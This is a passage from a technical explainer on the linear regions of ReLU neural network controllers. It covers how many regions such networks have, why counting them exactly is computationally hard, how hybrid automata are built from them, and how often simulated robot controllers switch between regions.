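Hanin and Rolnick prove a weaker result than this rule of thumb. Their theorem bounds the average number of regions per unit of volume, inside a large enough cube of input space, by (TN)ⁿ / n! when there are at least as many units as inputs. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' weighted sums can change with the input and on how tightly the biases can cluster. The weights and biases must be random with continuous distributions, and no two connections may share a weight. Because T is raised to the power n, with five inputs the bound is 32 times as large for T = 2 as for T = 1. The simpler formula without T, which applies to the whole input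 space, rests on a heuristic argument and on experiments.

Some of those experiments tested whether training increases the count. The theorem allows this, because T could grow as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task where having many regions should help. The formula predicts 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions before training. The count rose during training, and rose more when the networks had more to memorise, but never by more than a small constant factor.

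*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives exact region counts for larger trained networks. Gaines and Bi trained networks of various shapes to sort points into three clusters, then listed every region. The table shows their average counts for networks with four inputs, next to the rule of thumb and Serra and colleagues' upper bound, both calculated here from the layer widths.

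| Hidden layers | Units in total | Regions counted | N⁴ / 4! | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 2,517 |
| 2 of 16 | 32 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 6.3 million |
| 3 of 16 | 48 | 223,000 | 221,184 | 16 billion |
| 4 of 16 | 64 | 624,000 | 699,051 | 40 trillion |
| 4 of 4 | 16 | 448 | 2,731 | 16,645 |

In the first four rows, the rule of thumb is accurate to within about 12%, while the upper bound becomes useless after the first layer. The rule fails in the last row, where four layers of four units have only about a sixth of the predicted regions, probably because narrow layers pass on too little information for later layers to make many cuts. The rule is also less accurate with five inputs, where four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions instead of the predicted 8.9 million.

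Although these networks are classifiers rather than controllers, neither the bounds nor the heuristic depends on how the output is used. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which other trained networks also had fewer linear regions than the theoretical bounds allow.

### Why the number of inputs matters so much

The number of inputs is the exponent in the rule of thumb. One layer of 64 units has at most 2,081 regions with two inputs, but 679,121 with four. A pendulum needs two inputs, for its angle and speed, and a machine with two joints needs four. A network with 300 units and five inputs has on the order of 10¹⁰ regions. Inspecting each for one second would take more than 600 years. For 128 units and 17 inputs, a plausible size for a simulated walking robot, the formula gives about 10²¹.

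Many of these regions don't matter to an operator because they lie in parts of the input space that the machine never reaches, such as those with impossible speeds. According to Vincent and Schwager, networks with a few hundred units can have 100,000 to a million regions within a specified set of inputs. That is far fewer than 10¹⁰, but still far too many for a list of modes.

Shrinking the network helps only if it becomes very small. A single layer of 10 units with 10 inputs has 1,024 regions when its boundaries are in general position, because every on/off pattern of the units occurs. A layer of three units has only eight, but the controller can then respond to just three weighted sums of its ten measurements. Any controller with more than a few units therefore has too many regions for people to learn one by one. The regions could pass the first test only if people could learn the units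 instead, or could treat many regions as one.

### Why exact counting is hard

Counting the linear regions of a particular network exactly is computationally hard. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proof of a "yes" can be checked efficiently, even if finding one is slow. The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", contains the corresponding problems of counting solutions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and almost all experts believe that no #P-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

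Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from the problem of counting the pieces into which a set of hyperplanes divides space, which Nathan Linial had already shown to be #P-hard. Given any set of distinct hyperplanes through the origin, they build a network that has one unit per hyperplane and sums the units' outputs. They choose which side of each hyperplane turns its unit on so that no two pieces have the same law. The network then has exactly as many regions as there are pieces under every definition, so any efficient method for counting regions would also count the pieces efficiently.

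This is consistent with the simple formula for one layer, which is exact only for hyperplanes in general position. The hard cases are those in which many hyperplanes meet in special ways. Ordinary training seldom produces them. All of Gaines and Bi's one-layer networks with 16 units and four inputs had exactly the 2,517 regions that the formula gives. But in *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable by decreasing along all its trajectories. Such a function must have its lowest point at the equilibrium, so many boundaries usually meet there. One of their examples, with two inputs and eight units in one layer, has 16 regions, while eight lines in general position would make 37.

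With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether n statements can each be made true or false so that a list of conditions all hold, such as "the first is true or the third is false". The network has one input per statement, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Its first layer computes a penalty for every condition that fails and another for any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A single unit in the second layer subtracts these penalties from a small positive number and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If the problem has no solution, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one region. If it has a solution, the output rises above zero in a small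 area around the input that encodes it, which creates at least one more region. Deciding whether there is a second region therefore also decides whether the logic problem has a solution, and no known algorithm does that efficiently in every case.

A controller built this way would give the same command everywhere except, perhaps, near a few of the cube's 2ⁿ corners. Tests could easily miss such an exception, and an operator would have no reason to expect it. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces behaviour like this, but by the theorem, no efficient method can rule it out for every network unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently.

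Checking whether a network has more than one region is trivial for activation regions, since it does as soon as any first-layer unit responds to the input. Under the other definitions, the check is also easy for networks with one hidden layer. An algorithm groups the units that switch at the same hyperplane and checks whether the changes they cause cancel out, as they do for the two units max(0, e − 5) that the engineer added to the cruise control. Stargalla and colleagues show that checking whether a rewritten controller still computes exactly the same function is likewise easy when both networks have one hidden layer, but hard when they have two or more.

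An estimate would often be enough, but estimates with guaranteed accuracy are also hard to compute. For networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2ⁿ of the true number, which is about a million for 20 inputs. A weaker version of this result holds for two hidden layers, and the question is open for one. The rule of thumb is consistent with these theorems because it describes typical networks and gives no guarantee for any particular one.

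Stargalla and colleagues prove that activation regions, proper activation regions and affine regions can all be counted in polynomial space, which means that the memory required grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For activation regions, a program goes through all 2^N patterns. For each pattern, it checks whether any input produces it, adds one to the total if so, and discards the pattern. Affine regions are harder to count because two patterns can have the same law, and storing every law already seen would take too much memory. The program instead goes through every law that weights of the given precision could produce and checks whether the network uses it anywhere.

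Neither method is fast. Twenty units have about a million patterns, which a computer can check easily, but 128 units have more than 10³⁸. For convex regions, Stargalla and colleagues do not know whether any algorithm is certain to finish, because the space can be divided into convex pieces in infinitely many ways.

Practical programs avoid the impossible patterns by moving from each region to its neighbours, so their running time depends mainly on how many regions exist. This works only for small networks. Gaines and Bi had to stop after 8 million regions on a 128-unit network that predicted house prices from eight inputs. The rule of thumb gives an estimate of nearly 2 trillion regions for that network.

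Recent work has made these programs more general and faster. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) extends exact counting to networks in which some connections bypass a layer. Yarbrough and colleagues divide the work among many processors, which is possible because later layers cut up each first-layer region independently. They report that their program lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. But because the number of regions grows as Nⁿ, a program 150 times as fast can handle only about 2.7 times as many units in the same time with five inputs, and about 1.3 times as many with 17.

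## How is a hybrid automaton built from the regions?

Each activation pattern determines an affine control law, and that law and the plant together determine an equation of motion. To build a hybrid automaton, an engineer still has to find which patterns occur and which regions the machine can move between.

### Finding the regions

To limit the search, the engineer first fixes an operating domain, the range of states in which the machine is supposed to work. For a pendulum, this could be all angles from −180 to 180 degrees and all speeds up to some maximum. Adding these limits to the inequalities that define each region eliminates any region entirely outside the domain.

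Checking every conceivable pattern means solving one linear program per pattern, which is to maximize or minimize a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve each one quickly, but a network with 40 units has 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion.

Reachable Polyhedral Marching, the algorithm of Vincent and Schwager, avoids most of this work by moving from each region to its neighbours:

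1. Pick a point in the domain that is not on a boundary, run the network on it, and note which units are on. This pattern gives one inequality per unit.
2. Remove the inequalities that make no difference. The algorithm deletes duplicates, then leaves out each remaining inequality aᵀx ≤ b in turn and computes the largest value aᵀx can reach under the others. If that value is at most b, the inequality is redundant. Otherwise it forms a face of the region.
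3. Cross each face by flipping the units that switch there, which gives the neighbour's pattern.
4. Add every new pattern to a to-do list and repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

A chain of neighbours connects any two regions, so the search finds them all. Each region requires at most one linear program per unit, and a quick bounding-box test can remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities beforehand. One of Vincent and Schwager's examples has 40 units and 248 regions, so the search requires fewer than 10,000 linear programs instead of a trillion.

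Suppose the search in the three-unit controller starts at x = 0, where the pattern is 100. The first two units both give the inequality x ≥ −1, and the third gives x ≤ 1. Removing the duplicate leaves two faces. At x = 1, only the third unit switches, so the neighbour is 101. At x = −1, the first two units switch together, so the neighbour is 010. Region 101 has the inequalities x ≥ −1 and x ≥ 1. The first is redundant, so the only face leads back to 100. Region 010 also has a single face, which leads back to 100, so the search ends after visiting three of the eight possible patterns.

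Crossing a face is harder in a deep network because flipping one unit can force a later one to flip. For example, a second-layer unit whose only input is ReLU(x − 1) has a weighted sum of zero below x = 1, so it counts as off. Above x = 1, both units turn on, so an algorithm that flipped only the first-layer unit would produce a pattern that no region has. By Vincent and Schwager's theorem, the algorithm needs to check only the units whose boundary coincides with the face and those whose weighted sum is zero throughout the current region. All other units keep their settings.

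Gaines and Bi flip exactly one unit per face, which is correct except for special choices of weights. Their search also records which regions share a face, so it produces both the list of regions and the map of neighbours needed to build an automaton.

### Splitting layer by layer

A program can also divide the domain one layer at a time instead of moving between neighbouring regions. It splits the first layer's regions along the second layer's boundaries, and so on through the network. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a recursive procedure of this kind, which adds one layer's inequalities at each call and stops at the last layer. Listing regions explicitly is a fairly recent idea. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), who presented an algorithm for it in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, noted that earlier research had concentrated on counting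 regions.

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) split the domain one unit at a time. For each unit, their algorithm solves two linear programs to check whether the current piece contains points where the unit is on and points where it is off. If it contains only one kind, the algorithm rules out every pattern with the other setting for that piece. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the piece in two and fully explores one part before returning to the other.

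Vincent and Schwager point out that layer-by-layer methods have to keep all their intermediate pieces in memory and give no usable result if they stop early. Their own algorithm finishes one region at a time and then needs to store only that region's pattern. They compared the two approaches on networks that issue collision warnings for unmanned aircraft. When an unsafe input existed, their algorithm found it in 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer method took five to seven seconds. When no unsafe input existed, so both had to search the whole domain, their algorithm took about twice as long. An automaton needs the complete list of regions, so the second comparison is the relevant one here.

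Yarbrough and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their program crosses faces to find all the regions that one layer creates, then does the same for the next layer inside each region. When several units share a face, it flips them all. It also computes the largest ball that fits inside each new region and discards the region if the ball's radius is practically zero. In the three-unit controller, for example, the point x = −1 satisfies all the inequalities for both pattern 000 and pattern 110 if a unit on its boundary may count as either on or off, so a program that checked only whether a solution exists would add two discrete states that each consist of a single point.

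### From a list of regions to an automaton

Abate and colleagues describe how to turn such a list into an automaton. They want to know where a system with complicated equations of motion can go. They therefore train a small ReLU network to approximate those equations, prove that its error stays below some limit ε everywhere in the domain, and analyse the network instead. The network N outputs a velocity, and the approximate system is

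dx/dt = N(x) + d,

where d can be any disturbance no larger than ε. The corresponding automaton has these parts:

- **Discrete states.** There is one for each activation pattern that occurs in the domain.
- **Invariants.** An invariant is a condition that has to hold for as long as the automaton stays in a discrete state. Here, x has to lie in that region's polyhedron.
- **Flows.** The flow is the equation of motion in a discrete state, dx/dt = Aᵢx + bᵢ + d, where Aᵢx + bᵢ is the network's affine law in region i.
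- **Transitions.** There is a transition from region i to region j if the two share a face and the flow crosses it from i to j at some point.
- **Guards.** A guard is the condition under which a transition can happen. Here, x has to lie in the destination's polyhedron. Since neighbouring polyhedra overlap only at their boundary, the switch can happen only there.

In a follow-up paper, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) specify that a transition changes the discrete state but not x. Transitions in other hybrid automata can also change x. For example, the idealised ball's velocity reverses when it bounces.

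A program checks whether the flow crosses the face between regions i and j by taking the dot product of the velocity and the face's normal vector pointing out of i. If the result is positive at any point on the face, the automaton has a transition from i to j, and if it is negative at any point, the automaton has one from j to i. Many faces have transitions in both directions. For example, a cart whose state is its position and speed crosses a boundary at a position of one metre in one direction when it rolls forwards and in the other when it rolls back.

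In practice, Abate and colleagues use a faster rule and add a transition whenever two polyhedra share at least a corner. This is acceptable for their purpose, because extra transitions can add possible behaviour to the automaton but never remove any. However, they can make the diagram much more crowded, so a diagram meant for people should use the stricter rule. Gaines and Bi prove that, except for special weights, the regions of a network with n inputs have on average at most 2n neighbours across their faces, however large the network is. A region can have far more neighbours that touch it only at a corner or an edge. In a grid of six-dimensional cubes, each cube has 12 neighbours across its faces but touches 728 cubes in all.

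### From an approximate model to a controller

The same construction works for a controller and a plant. The controller's network outputs a command instead of a velocity, so for a linear plant the flow in region i is the closed-loop equation from earlier, with a disturbance d added to the right-hand side. Abate and colleagues need d because their network only approximates the system. A controller's network is part of the system, so its affine laws are exact, and d covers only the difference between the real plant and the linear model, which is zero if the model is perfect.

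The transitions depend on the plant as well as the network. If an engineer installs the same controller on a heavier machine, the automaton keeps its discrete states but may have different transitions between them. SpaceEx, the program that Abate and colleagues use to analyse their automata, is specialised for affine flows, so a nonlinear plant would need a piecewise affine approximation.

Abate and colleagues also note that neural network controllers act at discrete moments, while the networks in their method describe continuous motion. A machine with a digital controller can pass over whole regions between updates, so a transition can link two regions that do not touch. Testing for a transition from region i to region j therefore means checking whether any state in i has its next state in j. Each test is a linear program, but a thousand regions have about a million ordered pairs to test.

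### The three-unit controller as an automaton

Take the domain from −5 to 5. The three-unit controller and its plant then give an automaton with three discrete states:

| Discrete state | Invariant | Flow | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (010) | −5 ≤ x ≤ −1 | dx/dt = −x | Middle |
| Middle (100) | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | dx/dt = −x | none |
| Right (101) | 1 ≤ x ≤ 5 | dx/dt = x − 2 | Middle |

The velocity is +1 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 1, so the state moves into the middle from both the left and the right, and never leaves it. The faster rule would add arrows from the middle to both sides, because a face in one dimension is a single point and therefore also a corner. These arrows would not change the motion, since the flow would push the state straight back, but a reader of the diagram would wrongly conclude that the machine can leave the middle by itself.

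Even in the correct diagram, an arrow means only that some trajectory makes the switch, and others may never make it. Both outer discrete states have an arrow to the middle one, which has no arrow out, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the system always ends up there. From x = 2.1, beyond the unstable fixed point, it instead reaches the edge of the domain at x = 5 after about 3.4 time units. An operator would probably care about this event more than any other, but the automaton does not describe what happens afterwards. Finding the fixed point that separates the two outcomes requires analysing the flow.

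An imperfect plant model makes this boundary less clear. Suppose the real velocity can differ from the model's by up to 0.2. At x = −1 and x = 1 the speed is then between 0.8 and 1.2, so the arrows don't change. In the right-hand region, however, the state is certain to move towards the middle only if it starts below 1.8, and certain to move away only if it starts above 2.2. Between these values, the automaton allows both outcomes.

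### How large the automaton becomes

Abate and colleagues say that tools for analysing hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than about a hundred discrete states, and their own examples have well under that number. The table shows the size of each automaton, the total time for the procedure, and how much of that time SpaceEx took to calculate where the system could go. The equations of the two "non-Lipschitz" systems become infinitely steep at some points, which many other tools cannot handle.

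| System | State variables | Hidden units | Discrete states | Total time (s) | Final analysis (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 | 0.05 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 8 | 215 | 1.8 |
| Exponential | 2 | 14 + 14 | 12 | 308 | 3.3 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 5.5 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12 + 10 | 32 | 59 | 5.1 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 | 0.5 |

Nearly all the time went into training the networks and proving the limits on their errors. A finished controller with a linear plant needs neither step, so building and analysing an automaton of this size would take seconds. But few controllers are this small. Abate and colleagues chose small networks and small domains, and the number of discrete states rises quickly with more units or more state variables. With 20 units instead of 12, their steam governor network gave 236 discrete states on average.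 Edwards and colleagues were able to handle a water-tank system with six state variables by using only 16 units, which gave between 11 and 25 discrete states. The procedure took about seven minutes on average, and three runs failed to finish within half an hour.

These networks use their few regions efficiently. For the jet engine, Abate and colleagues compared their method with an older one that divides the domain into equal triangles and uses one affine law in each. With 32 triangles, the guaranteed error was 0.33. Networks with an average of 27 regions reduced it to 0.077, presumably because training puts the boundaries where the equations of motion bend most. This is some evidence that a trained network's regions are not arbitrary, although regions that make an approximation accurate may not be meaningful to a person.

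Larger networks have far more regions than the tools usually handle. Vincent and Schwager needed 44 hours to list the 93,298 regions of a network that models an aircraft taxiing with a camera, more than 900 times the usual number. Gaines and Bi's networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 units have about 624,000 regions with an average of 7.85 neighbours each, or roughly 2.4 million faces. In a closed loop, each face could have a transition in either direction. Gaines and Bi estimate that the two most distant regions in such a network are about 76 crossings apart, so a system moving between them would pass through dozens of discrete states even on the most direct route.

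### Looking several steps ahead

Predicting more than one step ahead also increases the number of regions. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two layers of 20 units to predict what state a van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a nonlinear system, will be in a tenth of a second later. They ran the oscillator's equations backwards in time, which gives it a stable fixed point. The network has no separate controller, but it has the same piecewise affine form as a closed loop with a digital controller.

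The ten-step prediction uses ten stacked copies of the network, with the output of each copy as the input of the next. The stacked network is a ReLU network with 400 units and 33,946 regions, compared with 248 regions in the original. Each region of the stacked network is a set of starting states that go through the same sequence of activation patterns over all ten steps.

This growth is much slower than it could be. Ten choices from 248 regions allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but almost none occur. The rule of thumb Nⁿ/n! may explain why. With two inputs, ten times as many units should give about 100 times as many regions, and the actual factor is 137. The agreement may be partly luck, because the theorem behind the rule does not cover networks whose copies share weights. If the rule held for stacked networks, a machine with six state variables would have about a million times as many regions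 when looking ten steps ahead.

The automaton itself does not grow in this way, because it stores only single transitions. As a result, some paths through the diagram may be impossible. The automaton can have transitions from region A to region B and from B to C even though no trajectory that enters B from A continues to C. Following the arrows is therefore not enough to tell what will happen after the next switch.

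Sometimes only some of the regions need to be examined. Vincent and Schwager looked for all the states from which the oscillator reaches a small area around its fixed point within ten steps. They first checked that the network's one-step map is continuous and has a continuous inverse, which guarantees that these states form a single connected set. The search could therefore start from a region known to belong to the set, spread outwards, and stop at the set's edge. It explored 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

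### Leaving the regions implicit

Engineers can also analyse a ReLU controller without listing its regions. One way is to write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z always lies between −a and a. Let y be its output, and let s be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Then the four inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a·s, y ≤ z + a·(1 − s)

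force y to equal max(0, z). If s is 1, the second and fourth inequalities together give y = z. If s is 0, the first and third give y = 0. A network with N units needs only 4N of these inequalities and N on/off variables, no matter how many regions it has. The solver tries different settings of the variables only as far as it needs to answer a particular question.

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, represent the same information with a geometric object called a hybrid zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points reached from a centre by adding certain vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In a hybrid zonotope, some multipliers must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations can restrict how the multipliers combine. A network with N units needs N two-valued multipliers, 4N ordinary ones and 3N equations. Each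 point in the hybrid zonotope pairs an input with its output, so the object represents the whole function.

Each activation region in the domain corresponds to one setting of the two-valued multipliers that satisfies the equations. For a network with 40 units and two inputs, Ortiz and colleagues found that 829 of the 2⁴⁰ settings satisfy them, close to the rule of thumb's estimate of 800. Checking whether a machine always reaches its target, or whether a particular transition can happen, again requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of two-valued variables. The compact form helps a computer answer such questions, but it doesn't provide a list of discrete states for an operator to learn.

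This form also grows more slowly as the number of steps increases, because each step adds only N more two-valued multipliers. Ortiz and colleagues demonstrated this with a 12-unit controller that updates once a second and brings an object to rest at a target by controlling its acceleration. The controller has 32 regions. Over five steps, the representation has 60 two-valued multipliers, which have 2⁶⁰ conceivable settings. But when the object started within a small range of positions and speeds, only eight sequences of affine laws were possible.

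## How many regions does a controller pass through while it runs?

A controller with billions of regions might use only a handful of them. For example, a machine that repeats one movement could pass through the same few regions each time, and an operator would then have only those few to learn. The total count doesn't show how many regions a controller uses, so researchers have run controllers and recorded which regions they pass through.

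*Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Cohan, 2021) compares the number of regions a network has with the number it passes through on a simple task, in which an object starts at rest and has to travel 100 units along a line. The network receives the object's position and velocity and outputs an acceleration. One network with two layers of four neurons had 14 regions in the range of states studied, and the object passed through nine of them. When Cohan spread the same number of neurons over more layers, the network had fewer regions, but the object visited a larger share of them.

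A larger network's controller can pass through only a tiny share of its regions during a run. The rule of thumb gives about 10²¹ regions for a walking robot's controller, and a run of 1,000 steps can visit at most 1,000 of them. Even so, 1,000 regions would mean 1,000 linear laws, which is far too many to learn.

### How to measure a run

The simplest method is to record the activation pattern at every time step. Suppose ten steps give the patterns A A A B B A A C C C. The controller has passed through three distinct regions and made three transitions, returning once to A. The ten steps form four separate stays, so the mean dwell time is 10 / 4 = 2.5 steps.

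A controller that visits U distinct regions in T steps makes at least U stays, so its mean dwell time is at most T/U steps.

Such a log misses any region that the machine jumps over between two steps. If a digital version of the three-unit controller moved the state from −1.5 to 1.5 in one step, the log would show a single change, from 010 to 101, and miss the middle region between them. Cohan and colleagues therefore join successive states with straight lines and calculate, layer by layer, where units switch along each line, which finds every region the line crosses. An operator would care more about the log, because the controller never applies the laws of the regions it jumps over. The count along the lines is a better measure of how finely the network divides the space along the machine's path.

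Activation regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. If the line between the network's inputs at two steps crosses even one region boundary, the controller applies a different region's law at the second step.

### Four simulated robots

Cohan and colleagues studied four simulated robots: HalfCheetah and Walker, which have two legs, the four-legged Ant, and Swimmer, which moves like a snake. They trained controllers with 18 network shapes, ranging from one to four hidden layers and 32 to 192 units, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each shape five times from different random seeds, for 2 million steps each time.

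They expected training to create more regions in the states that the robot visits often, because smaller regions allow finer control there. To check, they took a trajectory of the finished controller and counted how many boundaries it would have crossed at each earlier stage of training. For HalfCheetah the number rose gradually, by about 50% in total. They also calculated the density of transitions,

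ρ = R / (N · L),

where R is the number of transitions, N the number of units and L the length of the trajectory in the space of inputs. The density came out within about 30% of the same value for every network shape, so the number of transitions is roughly proportional to the number of units. Deeper networks had slightly more.

Trajectories with random actions had densities in the same range as those of the trained controller. Flat slices through the input space also looked similar. For a network with two layers of 32 units, a slice through three points of the final trajectory contained 1,365 regions before training and 1,467 after it, while a slice through three points of a random trajectory contained 1,708 before and 1,394 after. Training concentrated the regions only a little with these larger robots, whereas in the earlier toy task Cohan had seen them become visibly finer around the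 goal and along the path.

The results differ when crossings are counted along the trajectories the robot takes as it learns, instead of along a fixed trajectory. At first HalfCheetah crossed almost no boundaries. The count then rose steeply and levelled off, while the density fell, because the trajectories grew longer. The number of crossings therefore depends heavily on how much the robot moves.

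The table gives approximate ranges for the number of transitions along the final trajectory, read from the scales of Cohan and colleagues' charts. Each range covers three networks and all stages of training. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and LunarLander is a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land.

| Machine | Algorithm | Units | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
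| HalfCheetah | PPO | 32–128 | 10,000–50,000 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 64–192 | 20,000–80,000 |
| Ant | SAC | 64–192 | 10,000–50,000 |
| Walker | SAC | 64–192 | 2,000–16,000 |
| Swimmer | SAC | 64–192 | up to 4,000 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 32–128 | 100–600 |

A HalfCheetah run normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the PPO controllers crossed roughly 10 to 50 region boundaries per step. Very few steps can have ended in the region where they began.

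The robot has a cyclic gait and returned to some regions. But there were fewer than 30,000 repeat visits, so the network with about 50,000 transitions must have passed through roughly 20,000 different regions in one run. Most were regions it only crossed between steps.

### Does the result hold for other training methods and tasks?

Cohan and colleagues also trained 12 network shapes with SAC for 1 million steps. As with PPO, the density of regions started high, dropped quickly and then rose slowly. They suspect the early peak comes from the different starting weights and from a bonus SAC gives for random behaviour early in training. By the end, the densities along trained and random trajectories were again in the same range.

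The LunarLander experiment tested whether the results depend on a repetitive gait. The number of transitions along the final trajectory again rose gradually during training. LunarLander's density was nearly 40 times HalfCheetah's, but it had only about a hundredth as many transitions because its path through the input space is much shorter.

The definition of density explains how both can be true. If the state moves through the input space at speed v, the controller crosses about ρ · N · v boundaries per second, where ρ is the density and N is the number of neurons. With 64 neurons and a density of 0.012, which is typical of HalfCheetah, the controller crosses a boundary every 1.3 units of distance. A HalfCheetah trajectory can be about 30,000 units long, or 30 units per step, which gives about 23 crossings per step. A slower machine with the same network would stay longer in each region.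 Updating the commands more often would increase the number of steps spent in each region, but not the time.

The last check used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy recorded actions. For each network shape, Cohan and colleagues recorded 500 runs of a trained HalfCheetah controller and trained new networks of that shape on the recordings until they earned similar rewards. These copies had much lower densities and far fewer transitions, and their densities did not rise during training. The cause could be the different starting weights, or the fact that a copy is trained on the whole range of states from the start, while a network learning by trial and error reaches them gradually. Either way, two controllers that do a task about equally well can pass through very different numbers of regions. The comparison is imperfect because the copies' trajectories were also shorter, so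 they did not move in exactly the same way.

### A new law at almost every step

Wabartha and Pineau counted only the linear functions that a controller applies. Their robot was also a simulated cheetah, but the task, Cheetah run, came from a different collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. They trained the controller with SAC, let it run for 1,000 steps, and recorded after each step how many different linear functions it had used so far. Over ten repetitions, the count climbed in almost a straight line to about 950, with little variation between runs.

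The mean dwell time was therefore at most 1,000 / 950, or about 1.05 steps. The 1,000 steps represent ten seconds, so each law lasted about a hundredth of a second. Wabartha and Pineau chose this task because a running gait should favour reusing laws, but only about 50 of the 1,000 steps used a law that had already occurred.

They describe the controller as small, but their list of settings shows two hidden layers of 1,024 units. That is more than ten times as many units as the largest PPO network of Cohan and colleagues has, and one would expect such a large network to return to the same regions less often.

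Smaller networks did reuse the same laws more. Wabartha and Pineau trained versions with one to three layers and 2 to 256 units per layer, and ran each 100 times. Controllers that used no more than 100 different laws per run earned an average reward of just over 600, compared with about 800 for the larger ones. Controllers needed at least 200 laws to reach 700, so their mean dwell time was still at most five steps, or a twentieth of a second.

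In a separate experiment, they added a penalty on large weights, hoping the controller would use fewer laws. The large network still used more than 900 laws until the penalty was strong enough to reduce it to a single law, and then it earned almost no reward. A network with four units used between four and ten laws on average, but its reward was only about 385 to 430.

### Why the two studies give different numbers

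One study reports tens of thousands of transitions and the other reports 950 laws, but these counts measure different things. The line count has no upper limit, while the count of applied laws cannot exceed the number of steps. Each step also lasts 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah, five times as long as in Cheetah run, so the state has more time to cross boundaries.

They agree on dwell time. With ten or more crossings per step, the controller applies a new region's law at nearly every step, as Wabartha and Pineau observed directly.

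The two studies seem to disagree about how often a controller revisits regions. Cohan and colleagues found many revisits. Network size probably explains some of the difference, because a smaller network has larger regions, and a gait that varies slightly from stride to stride is more likely to return to the same ones. The line count also includes revisits to regions that the robot only passes through between steps. Applying both methods to the same controller would show how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this.

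### Real robots and drones

All these counts come from simulations. Recent work on real machines uses similar networks, but their region counts do not seem to have been published. For example, *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a neural controller that flew a real drone. The controller has 15 inputs and two ReLU layers of 64 and 32 units, well within the range that Cohan and colleagues studied. Each activation pattern would fit into 12 bytes, so logging the patterns during a flight should be easy.

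In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use activation regions to explain why a real four-legged robot can learn to walk from so little data. Learning the right response inside one region is like fitting a straight line, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of coefficients in the control law, not on the size of the network. They also argue that the gait is stable as long as the feedback is accurate at a few critical moments, mainly when feet touch the ground.

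They treat the regions as nearly independent because different regions use different units. Wabartha and Pineau say the opposite of their own controller, whose laws share many parameters, so what it learns in one region carries over to others. If the walking robot changes region as often as the simulated cheetah, few regions will contain more than one or two of the recorded states. That is too few to fit a separate law in each region, so the laws would have to share parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many regions their robot passes through, so it is unclear which description fits it better.

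### Are there few enough, and do they last long enough?

The running robots' controllers have too many regions for each to serve as an operating mode, even counting only the regions the controller uses. Ten seconds of running involves 950 control laws, far more than the eleven named modes in the flight guidance system. *REALM* (2026), which proposes a way to simplify ReLU networks, likewise warns that the exact division into regions can be too fine to give interpretable regimes.

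The running motion itself can be described with fewer distinctions. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) sorts the states of a HalfCheetah controller into ten phases, such as landing on the front leg or rising into the air. The robot goes through them in one of two recurring orders. The paper finds these phases by grouping similar states, without using the network's regions.

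These robots' controllers also spend far too little time in a region to pass the duration test. People need roughly a fifth of a second to react even to a signal they expect, and the cheetah's controller goes through about 20 control laws in that time.

A controller with few regions would not necessarily stay in each one for long, because a trajectory can cut across the corner of a large region and leave it almost at once. *Synthesis of Limit Cycles and Reference Tracking via Switching Affine Systems* (2026) simulates a system that has six regions but is not a neural network. The system cycles repeatedly through all six, and its shortest stay in a region lasts 0.0098 time units.

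Controllers for slower machines might stay in each region longer. If a LunarLander flight takes 300 steps, 100 transitions would mean a change every three steps. At the simulator's 50 steps per second, that is only 0.06 seconds, but still much longer than the cheetah's dwell time. The toy cruise control could stay in one region for many seconds while the car gathers speed. The measurements rule out regions as operating modes for fast simulated robots with networks of ordinary size. Finding out whether regions could serve as modes for a controller with a few units on a slow machine would require logging its activation patterns.

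## Do region boundaries mark changes in behaviour?

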